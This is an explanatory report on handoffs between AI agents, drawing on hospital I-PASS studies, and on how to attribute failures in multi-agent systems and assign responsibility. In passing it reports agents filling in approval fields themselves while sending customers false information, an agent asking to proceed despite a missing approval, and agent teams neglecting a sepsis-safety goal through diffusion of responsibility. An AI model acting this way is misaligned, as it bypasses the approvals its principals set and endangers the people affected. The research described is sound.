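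A medical error here is a preventable failure in care, whether or not it hurts anyone. A preventable adverse event is an injury caused by such an error. The table gives the number of each per 100 admissions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors in the patient's history or physical examination | 0.8 | 0 |
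| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

After I-PASS was introduced, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable adverse events by 30 per cent. Handoffs took barely longer, averaging 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. Research nurses looked for possible errors in medical records, orders and staff reports. They knew whether the hospital had introduced I-PASS, but the two doctors who then classified each incident did not. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed. It would probably have fallen too if the patients had just been healthier in the second period.

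Results varied widely between hospitals. All nine improved their handoffs, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could be due to chance. At another, it fell from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17 per cent instead of 23.

Nearly half of the errors before the programme involved medication, and these hardly decreased. This is not very surprising, because better handoffs can't prevent mistakes unrelated to handoffs. Errors in histories and examinations fell from 43 to none, which is harder to explain. A change in how people recorded these errors may have contributed, but they were a small part of the total.

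The larger weakness is that the study didn't include comparable hospitals without the programme over the same period. Hospitals usually run several safety projects at once, and the others may have produced some of the improvement. Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't firmly establish that the programme caused the improvement.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the mnemonic from the effects of the other changes that came with it. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and had a computer module for further study. Senior colleagues watched their handoffs and gave feedback. The hospitals redesigned their written handoff forms and put up posters. A company that copied only the five headings into a message format would use a small part of what the hospitals tested.

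### A larger follow-up with weaker measurements

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. Experienced outside doctors coached each hospital. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five parts rose from 20 to 66 per cent, and the share of written ones from 10 to 74 per cent. Harm that trainee doctors blamed on a poor handoff fell by 47 per cent, with major harm falling from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

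The 47 per cent reduction and the earlier 30 per cent reduction measure different things. In the nine hospitals, investigators searched for errors of every kind. In the 32, the trainees themselves reported how many of their patients were harmed because of a handoff, and only 59 per cent responded. They had spent months learning that I-PASS prevents such harm, which may have influenced their answers. The training could also have made them more alert to handoff problems, in which case the true reduction would be larger than reported.

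This study had no control group either. Six of its authors hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, though they designed the study before the company existed and had separate statisticians analyse the data. The results are good evidence that many kinds of hospital can adopt I-PASS, but weaker evidence about how much harm it prevents.

### Better handoffs without measurably better outcomes

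Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In Argentina, six children's intensive care units adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, in random order. The doctors followed the format much more closely afterwards, but the rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient days. The margin of error runs from a 26 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase, so the programme may have had a moderate benefit that the trial couldn't detect. Intensive care staff also watch patients closely, and may notice a problem even if it was left out of the handoff.

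Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomly assigned 18 ward teams in Vancouver to a structured handoff or their usual practice. The structured teams used a different mnemonic from I-PASS and had only 45 minutes of training. They handed over more patients to the night doctor, 62.9 per 1,000 patient nights compared with 46.9. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8 per cent of the patients handed over by the structured teams (12 of 250) and 4.1 per cent of those handed over by the others (8 of 196). With so few errors, the trial couldn't have reliably detected even a halving of the rate.

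The result was similar in orthopaedic surgery. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted I-PASS for two trauma centres and built it into the electronic record. Eight of nine elements of a good handoff became more common and remained so 18 months later. But the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients from before the change and 972 from after it. They suggest that they may have had too few patients to detect an effect, and that many things besides handoffs influence readmission. They also note that they checked whether the elements were present, but not whether the information was accurate.

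These studies are strong evidence that training and a fixed format make handoffs more complete. They are less convincing on whether patients come to less harm. The studies that found a reduction in harm had extensive training and careful support, but the people who developed I-PASS also ran them. Limited training might explain the result in Vancouver, but it doesn't explain the result in Argentina well, because doctors there also had workshops, simulation exercises and feedback.

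### Routines lapse

A good handoff routine may not last. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, returned to a children's ward where an earlier project had been very successful. The share of handoffs that included the receiver's synthesis had fallen from 97 per cent at the end of that project to 25 per cent eighteen months later. The share that stated how ill the patient was had fallen from 97 to 13 per cent, though the observer accepted only the official terms, so "doing well" didn't count as "stable".

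By then the ward had introduced CORES, a program that arranges each patient's information under the I-PASS headings and automatically fills in the latest test results. All the doctors who answered a survey said it had improved their handoffs. But on average they mentioned only 47 per cent of the required elements in conversation, and an hour's refresher lecture raised this to 67 per cent. Tufts and colleagues suspect that the doctors relied on the screen and no longer felt they had to say everything. Nobody measured compliance just before the program arrived, so it might have been even lower without it.

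The receiver's synthesis seems especially hard to establish. After Soares and colleagues trained doctors at a Brazilian children's hospital, contingency plans rose from 16 to 73 per cent of handoffs, but the synthesis, already rare, became 12 per cent less common. The researchers believe the doctors thought repeating what both sides had just heard was a waste of time. In the emergency department that Heilman and colleagues studied, most staff wanted to postpone the synthesis until the sender had gone through every patient, and then keep it to a sentence or two for each. This saves time, but the receiver has to remember more before anyone checks it.

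Senders also lose interest if they think nobody is reading. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a written form based on I-PASS at a hospital in Atlanta. Staff used the form 45 per cent of the time during the trial and stopped using it when the trial ended. In interviews, some said they had written advice for the night shift and then found that nobody had followed it. Many preferred the hospital's chat system, partly because the receiver could reply.

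### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of I-PASS, SBAR or read-back in handoffs between AI agents. The closest experiment is probably the one with AgentAsk, the small model that asks agents questions between messages but doesn't ask the receiver to restate the task. The case for using these routines with agents is based on an analogy, which assumes that agents' handoffs fail in the same ways as doctors' and that a routine which helps doctors would help agents for the same reasons.

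Agents also leave out details, pass on tasks that nobody owns and bury urgent conditions among ordinary remarks, but the causes are partly different. A doctor has two or three minutes per patient at the end of a long shift, and a mnemonic helps a tired person remember what to say. An agent doesn't tire, and it can attach the entire record when confidentiality allows. That makes I-PASS less valuable as a memory aid, but its first part may become more valuable, because an agent that receives a long record still has to work out what matters most in it. In HSC-Bench, the test of agents taking over work from GPT-5, the receiving agents often failed to use information they had been given.

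Compliance should be much easier to achieve with agents, because a program can reject any handoff that lacks an action list, as strictly after 18 months as on the first day. But the program only checks that the field isn't empty. The orthopaedic study had the same limitation, and in the simulated company that Ma and colleagues built, agents filled in approval fields themselves and still sent customers false information. An agent will also keep writing notes that no other agent uses, whereas the doctors in Atlanta complained and then gave up, so the hospital at least learned that something was wrong.

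The analogy is weakest for read-back. A doctor who summarises a case correctly has probably understood it and will probably act accordingly. An accurate summary from an agent is weaker evidence of what it will do next, because language models are extremely good at rewording text. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the agent acknowledged that an approval was missing and then asked to send the document anyway. It would very likely have passed a read-back. Read-back can still expose a difference in meaning, such as the one over the delivery date, but it protects less against an agent that describes a condition correctly and then doesn't follow it.

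Doctors also share a profession, which helps them fill many of the gaps in a brief message, but they don't always agree on terms. Stenquist and colleagues note that medicine has no formal definition of "stable", "watcher" and "unstable", and the orthopaedic staff called only 1.6 per cent of their patients watchers, which the researchers think is too few. Agents from different vendors have even less in common, because nobody has trained them together in how to hand over an order. Unlike a doctor, who can examine the patient if a handoff seems odd, the procurement agent can't inspect the docking stations.

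A doctor who ignores a handoff risks a reprimand or the loss of a licence, and so has a personal reason to ask when something is unclear. An agent faces no such consequences, so the incentive has to work through the companies behind it, which may not learn of the problem until much later. The results from Geneva and Chicago show that professional sanctions don't guarantee good handoffs. But the hospital studies all took place where such sanctions existed, so they can't show how well a handoff routine works without them.

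Most of the evidence also comes from handoffs between colleagues in one hospital. In the 32-hospital study, Starmer and colleagues caution that transfers between institutions are more complicated and need separate research. The findings therefore apply best to the handoff from the assistant to the procurement agent, since both work for the employer. They apply less well to the order sent to the supplier, because the two companies have different interests and the buyer can't tell the sales agent everything.

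Handoffs are much easier to experiment on with agents than with doctors. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice, and doctors who have learned a routine can't unlearn it to serve as a control group. An employer can run the same invented laptop order thousands of times, choosing at random which parts of I-PASS each handoff includes. I-PASS has five parts, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough to test them all. Such an experiment could separate the effect of read-back from that of the action list, which the nine-hospital study could not do. It would need to count wrong orders as well as incomplete messages, because in several hospitals the messages improved but the outcomes didn't measurably change.

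## Finding which agent caused a failure

If 40 laptops arrive and none works with the docking stations, the employer needs to know which of the four agents to fix. Causal attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. It doesn't settle who has to pay, since a company may be responsible for a mistake that began in someone else's agent.

Researchers usually define the cause with a counterfactual test. They imagine correcting one step of the failed run, let everything after it unfold from the correction, and ask whether the outcome would then have been right. Several steps often pass this test, so Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow the common rule of choosing the earliest. If i is the number of a step, the decisive step is:

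i* = min { i : correcting step i would have saved the outcome }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

### Three versions of the laptop order

In the simplest version, the assistant writes the wrong model number and every other agent works correctly. If the assistant had written the right number, the right laptops would have arrived. The procurement agent could also have saved the order by replacing the number, so the rule needs the word "earliest" to identify the assistant's step as the decisive one.

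Suppose that the assistant gets the number wrong and the sales agent also books delivery for the wrong week. If an investigator corrects only one of these errors, the order still fails, because either the right laptops arrive a week late or the wrong laptops arrive on time. Neither step therefore counts as decisive, although each error was enough to ruin the order by itself. The investigator can correct steps in pairs instead, but a log of 30 steps contains 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs.

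The budget fault has the opposite problem, because all three steps pass the test. The assistant forwards the limit in the employee's words, the sales agent quotes without tax because its business customers expect that, and the procurement agent compares the two numbers correctly. The order would have stayed within the limit if the assistant had added "including tax", if the sales agent had quoted the total, or if the procurement agent had asked whether the price included tax. The rule picks the assistant only because it acted first. It would be more useful to report that the two companies never agreed on what the price included.

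*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule: the decisive step is the earliest one after which failure was inevitable, taking each agent's duties into account. Suppose the procurement agent had the job of checking model numbers against a list of compatible laptops and missed the error. The order could still have been corrected after the assistant's mistake, so the decisive step is the procurement agent's failed check. Applying the two rules to the same log can thus identify different agents. An employer will prefer the first rule if it wants to prevent the original error and the second if it wants its checks to work.

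### Why blame drifts to the last agent

The damage usually becomes visible at the end of a chain, so people suspect whichever agent acted there. The payment agent is easy to blame because its action left a dated bank transfer, but it had correctly matched an invoice to an order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

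Automated tools also have trouble with early errors. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and tested how often a language model could find the decisive step. In runs from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs a fixed team, the model found 8 per cent of decisive steps in the first third of the run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. A bad plan may have no visible effect until the work based on it fails, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a contradiction nearby. In the other two systems, accuracy depended little on position. But the laptop order has the features that probably made early errors hard to find in Magentic-One, since its first message determines most of what follows and nothing looks wrong until delivery.

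### What kinds of failure arise between agents

Classifying a failure is easier than locating its cause. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt at classification, draws on 1,642 runs from seven systems for programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the runs without a prepared list of faults and noted what went wrong. The researchers turned these notes into a list of 14 types of failure, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then labelled small batches of runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement in the final rounds was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the whole collection, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

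The agreement score of 0.88 shows that people can learn to apply the list consistently. It is weaker evidence that people who had not worked together would agree, because the annotators had already settled their differences on earlier batches and labelled only 15 runs in all.

About 44 per cent of the failures came under system design, which includes repeating steps and not noticing that a task is finished. Another 24 per cent involved missing or faulty checks. The remaining 32 per cent came under misalignment between agents, but this share somewhat overstates how many failures arose between agents. The largest type in this category, at 13.2 percentage points, is a mismatch between an agent's action and its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that type, the share is about 19 per cent.

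Only 0.85 per cent of the failures counted as withholding information from another agent. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who classed 29 per cent of message errors as missing details. The two studies counted different things, but the low figure may also reflect how hard it is to see an omission in a log. Someone reading the assistant's request won't see that the docking stations are missing without the employee's original words. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classified 3,211 failed runs, also lists poor information sharing among its rarest labels.

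A label also doesn't establish the cause of a failure, since different faults can leave the same gap in a log, as with the docking stations. Cemri and colleagues found faulty checks even in many successful runs. Their experiments with ChatDev, a system of agents that write software, are better evidence of causes. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 per cent, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 per cent. These results show that ChatDev's design contributed to failures in general, but not which step caused a particular run to fail.

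### How accurately software can name the agent and the step

Most researchers test automated attribution on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 2025. It contains 126 short logs and 58 longer ones, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best of the original methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

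Accuracy has risen considerably since then. The first four rows of the table come from Liao and colleagues. The last three come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave newer models the logs with simple instructions.

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
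|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| EMFA (October 2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

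The original methods did worse than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure in short logs. The best 2026 methods find it about 50 per cent of the time in short logs and 33 to 39 per cent of the time in long ones. Accuracy at naming the agent responsible has improved mainly on long logs, where the best methods reach 74 to 82 per cent.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. The newer models' scores are consistent with test sets of only 28 long and 63 short logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. Opus 4.8's 39.3 per cent corresponds to 11 of 28 logs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 58 per cent. The benchmark's answers have been public since 2025, so the newer models may also have seen them during training.

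EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, follows information through the log. It finds the step where the failure became visible, identifies the earlier steps that supplied its information, and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these findings it selects up to four suspects, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run. Step accuracy on long logs fell from 32.8 to 19.0 per cent when a model chose the suspects directly from the log and the final judgement stayed the same. Tracing the flow of information therefore seems to matter, and it is possible only if the log records what each agent received and from whom.

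Zheng and colleagues found that smaller models' internal activations contain more information about the decisive step than their answers do. When asked, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of short logs. A simple classifier using the model's activations found it in 47.6 per cent. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where mistakes tend to occur in those logs. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a customer won't normally have for a vendor's agent.

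### When experts disagree about the cause

Part of the remaining inaccuracy comes from the answers that the benchmarks count as correct. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an expert blamed an early step because the agents had not searched the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to begin by writing code. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per log would count one of these experts as wrong.

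In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen. Their conclusion is convincing for cases like the budget fault, where several answers are reasonable. It is less reassuring for an employer that has to decide which agent to change, because a list of plausible causes doesn't show which one to change. The researchers suggest starting with steps that every expert marked.

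Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between experts. In *ReCast* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each picked a root cause for 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs (51 per cent), and two of the three agreed in another 346. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so some of the unanimous answers are probably wrong too.

*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to the original benchmark, doesn't need expert opinion. Its developers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and planted one error there, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that saw only one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, another benchmark, by doing better on planted errors and worse on natural ones. The classifier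 couldn't trace an error from one agent to the next, so it must have relied on clues within single messages.

### Rerunning the order instead of reading about it

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected part of what the agent sees, and run it again. For the laptop order, the employer would restore the procurement agent to the moment it received the request, correct the model number, and see which laptops it ordered. The test must start before the real order, because correcting the message afterwards would leave the agent with the right number in its history but the wrong laptops already ordered.

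A restored system can behave differently from the original if its saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed program replaced the language model. Copies restored from the same saved state behaved identically to each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies met different tool failures from the original run. When the researchers saved that position as well, every copy matched the original.

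The final results were the same in all 24 cases, so comparing only the outcomes would have hidden the problem. Agents based on language models are likely to vary more, and exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. An investigator can then run the original and corrected versions many times each and compare how often the failure occurs. If the wrong laptops arrive in 49 of 50 runs with the original number and in 1 of 50 with the corrected one, small differences between runs hardly affect the conclusion.

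Chen and colleagues found that rerunning the system from the suspected step raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. This may understate the method's value, because the benchmark's correct answers were based on expert judgement. If a rerun showed that the experts were wrong, the benchmark would have counted the corrected answer as a mistake.

### When each company holds part of the record

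None of these experiments divided the record between companies. In the laptop order, no single party has the whole of it.

| Record | Who has it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's words and the assistant's request | Employer, vendor A | Whether the assistant changed the model number |
| The procurement agent's instructions and intermediate steps | Vendor B, perhaps the employer | Whether it saw the missing approval as a condition |
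| Messages between the procurement and sales agents | Both companies | Which model and date they agreed on |
| The sales agent's instructions and price rules | Supplier, vendor C | What "delivered" and "price" meant to it |
| The invoice check and the transfer | Employer, vendor D | What the payment agent compared |

Chen and colleagues found that withholding the inputs each agent received and the description of the system reduced a model's accuracy from 62 to 51 per cent for naming the agent that caused a failure, and from 28 to 16 per cent for naming the step. They also judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, because those logs contain only what the agents produced. The employer would know even less about the supplier's side, because it sees only the messages addressed to its own agent.

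Reid and colleagues describe the attribution chain as broken when nobody can trace damage back to the agent where it began and the organisation behind that agent. They propose combining identities that all the companies recognise, records that each participant signs, and a shared log in which later changes can be detected.

Shared identities let an investigator recognize the same agent in different companies' logs. The procurement agent may appear as "buyer-02" in the employer's log but only as an account number in the supplier's. A joint log then puts events in order.

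The software can make changes detectable by storing a hash of the previous entry with each new one. If the supplier rewrites Tuesday's entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored on Wednesday. The supplier could also recalculate the hashes in every later entry, but the employer could detect this if it had kept a copy of one of the later hashes.

### What a signature proves

A company signs a record with a secret key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed this record and that nobody has altered it since. If vendor A later claims that its assistant sent a different model number, the signed request settles the dispute.

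A signed record can still be false. The assistant can sign a request for the wrong laptop, and a signed "security approval: granted" looks just as valid if the security department never saw the request. The record can also be incomplete, because a company can leave out an entry and sign the rest. If the missing entry is a message between companies, the other side's copy would reveal the gap. But if the sales agent ignored a warning from the supplier's own stock system, the buyer would have no copy of that warning.

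Even when the signed content is wrong, signatures help identify who introduced the error. If the order already contained the wrong number when it reached the supplier, the cause is on the buyer's side, and the buyer can continue the search in its own records.

### Standards for identity and for joining records

A signature identifies the holder of a key, but not whom the agent was acting for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose a solution based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many website logins. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The supplier could then check that the procurement agent is buying for the employer, without a private arrangement like Eon's, which wrote the user into the context identifier.

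This proposal helps more with finding the person or organisation answerable for an action (principal attribution) than with finding the faulty step, since an agent with valid credentials can still order the wrong laptop. The token could also reveal too much. If it included a limit of 60,000 euros, the supplier would learn the employer's budget. Trujillo's IETF draft is also mainly about identity and permission.

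Developers can join the records by building on Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Each request carries one identifier for the whole transaction and another for the operation that sent it. If every company's software stores the transaction identifier and passes it on, an investigator can collect all the records of the laptop order with one search. That identifier would link the records even when A2A gives the procurement agent's exchange with the supplier a new context identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, adds common names for the recorded data.

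Trace Context shows that one request followed from another, but not which information the agent used. The procurement agent may have taken the model number from the assistant's message, an old order or a catalogue, and the identifiers would be the same in all three cases. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a study of attacks, found that protocols' own logs rarely identified the problem agent, but records linking outputs to their later use usually did.

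*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a different method for cases where the logs are lost, which builds traces of each agent's contribution into the text as the agents generate it. This could help with a long report that several agents wrote. It would probably do little for the laptop order, because a model number is too short to carry such a trace.

### Will companies share their logs?

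A company has good reasons to refuse to share its logs. They may contain price limits, confidential instructions and other customers' data, and they may become evidence against the company. A supplier in particular gains little from showing a dissatisfied customer how its sales agent sets prices.

Companies can trace some faults using only the messages that passed between them, which both already have. Those messages are enough to establish that the wrong model number came from the buyer's side. The delivery date is harder to trace because both sides wrote "Friday", and the disagreement becomes visible only when the supplier reveals how its system defines "delivered".

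The supplier could disclose that definition without opening the rest of its log. If it gave the employer a hash of each entry when the events happened, it could later show a single entry and prove that the entry hadn't changed. The supplier would still choose which entries to show, so the employer could miss one that changes the meaning of the one it was shown.

A neutral investigator could read both logs in confidence and report only the conclusion. There is a precedent in aviation, where accident investigations under international rules aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. That gives airlines and manufacturers more reason to cooperate, though laws also compel them to. Such an investigation would cost too much for one order of 40 laptops, but it might be worthwhile for a large loss or for a marketplace where the same fault affects hundreds of buyers. The investigator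 would also need permission to rerun both companies' agents in a test environment, because experts would often disagree even with the complete log.

Companies are more likely to accept any of these arrangements before a failure than after one. When they sign a contract, neither knows whose agent will make the expensive mistake, so both have some reason to want a usable record. Once the wrong laptops have arrived, each company can first check its own log to see whether sharing it would help its case.

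## Who is responsible when a chain fails

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who has to explain it or who pays for it. These questions have different answers if, for example, the procurement agent orders 40 laptops before the security department has approved them, and the department then rejects the model. The logs may prove that the assistant chose the wrong model number, but that doesn't settle who pays to send the laptops back.

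| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Who caused it? | The procurement agent, which placed the order |
| Who had the duty to prevent it? | The manager who let the agent order without a check on approvals |
| Who must explain it? | Vendor B, which knows how its agent handles such remarks |
| Who pays? | The employer, as the buyer |

An agent can be the answer only to the question about cause. The other three need a person or an organisation.

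### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the mistake. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because the individuals who did know would then escape blame.

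Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, since many people and companies contribute to one piece of software. She described three other obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for what it does.

Thompson's approach gives an uncomfortable result for the budget fault in the laptop order, because the employee, the supplier and the administrator who connected the agents can all honestly plead ignorance. The employee and the supplier followed their usual practice, and the administrator relied on the vendors' descriptions. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and can be attributed only to all the participating agents together. They recommend that a company decide in advance which system owner or approver will answer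 for what, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

### Connecting an agent to its principal

Reid and colleagues describe three ways principal attribution can fail even when investigators know which agent was at fault. The agent may act through an account that several principals share, so the log shows that "purchasing" ordered the laptops but not for whom. One agent may serve several principals without recording which one each task was for. Or the company's identity system may never have linked the agent to anyone.

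Reid and colleagues see these as gaps in a company's controls that existing standards can close. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and permissions, and a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

When an agent has a named owner, investigators know who must explain a failure, but that person may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. An IT manager listed as the owner of the procurement agent can't inspect its model or stop vendor B from replacing that model. Naming an owner does little to prevent failures unless that person can stop the agent.

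### Teams of agents that leave safety to each other

Responsibility can also lapse while the work is still going on. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. One of the thirteen risks Ma and colleagues list is a version of it in which agents delegate work and nobody clearly has the duty to verify it.

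*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of AI agents. The study built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), which found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. The new study compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who each built one part.

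In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could meet both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least 1,445 dollars. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

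Teams usually chose lower costs. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis patients the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models. The pattern partly reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one agent, or of a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

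The table gives the gain in safety over the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The last column is the share of the sepsis gain that the researchers could link to testing the finished program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task | Sepsis gain linked to the behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points | 84% |
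| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 | 62% |

On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and less likely to act when they saw that it missed patients. Programmer agents that had finished their own part tended to treat the result as another agent's responsibility. When the researchers compared runs that matched on whether agents tested the program, noticed the problem and fixed it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. This reduction is the basis for attributing 84 per cent of the gap to diffusion of responsibility.

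The 84 per cent is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours, so something else may have influenced both the behaviours and the result. A language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts after being given the outcome of each run. It had to support every finding with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced which behaviours it identified. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

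On the sepsis task, reviews by separate agents, the other programmers or the manager did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Neither did making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but made no clear difference on average.

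Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file, whoever had written it. On the sepsis task, this raised safety by 26.4 points, enough to remove the gap on average, though it had no effect with Claude Opus 4.1. On the news task, a lead alone made no clear difference. Combining a lead with a written specification was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. The specification seems to work by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program.

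None of these teams mixed vendors. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, in the same software, with access to the same files, so the result applies best to the employer's own three agents. The employer could make the procurement agent responsible for the whole order and let it block the payment agent, but it can't give it the power to correct the supplier's agent. The sepsis agents could also see that their goals conflicted, much as Friday's deadline conflicts with the missing approval. A safety lead would help much less with the wrong model number, because it looks fine to everyone.

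### What EU product liability covers

The law mostly deals with failures after somebody has suffered a loss. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the rules now emerging for AI agents are written for a single agent, although agents from different companies already delegate work to one another.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December no court has applied it. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market.

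The laptop order falls outside the new directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. An employer with 40 unsuitable laptops has suffered none of these harms.

Suppose instead that the agents order the wrong chargers and one of them starts a fire in an employee's home. The employee could claim compensation from an agent's vendor if the agent didn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, a court has to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with the agent, including products they connect to it. Vendor B may therefore have to anticipate faulty requests from other vendors' agents, though it is unclear how far this duty goes.

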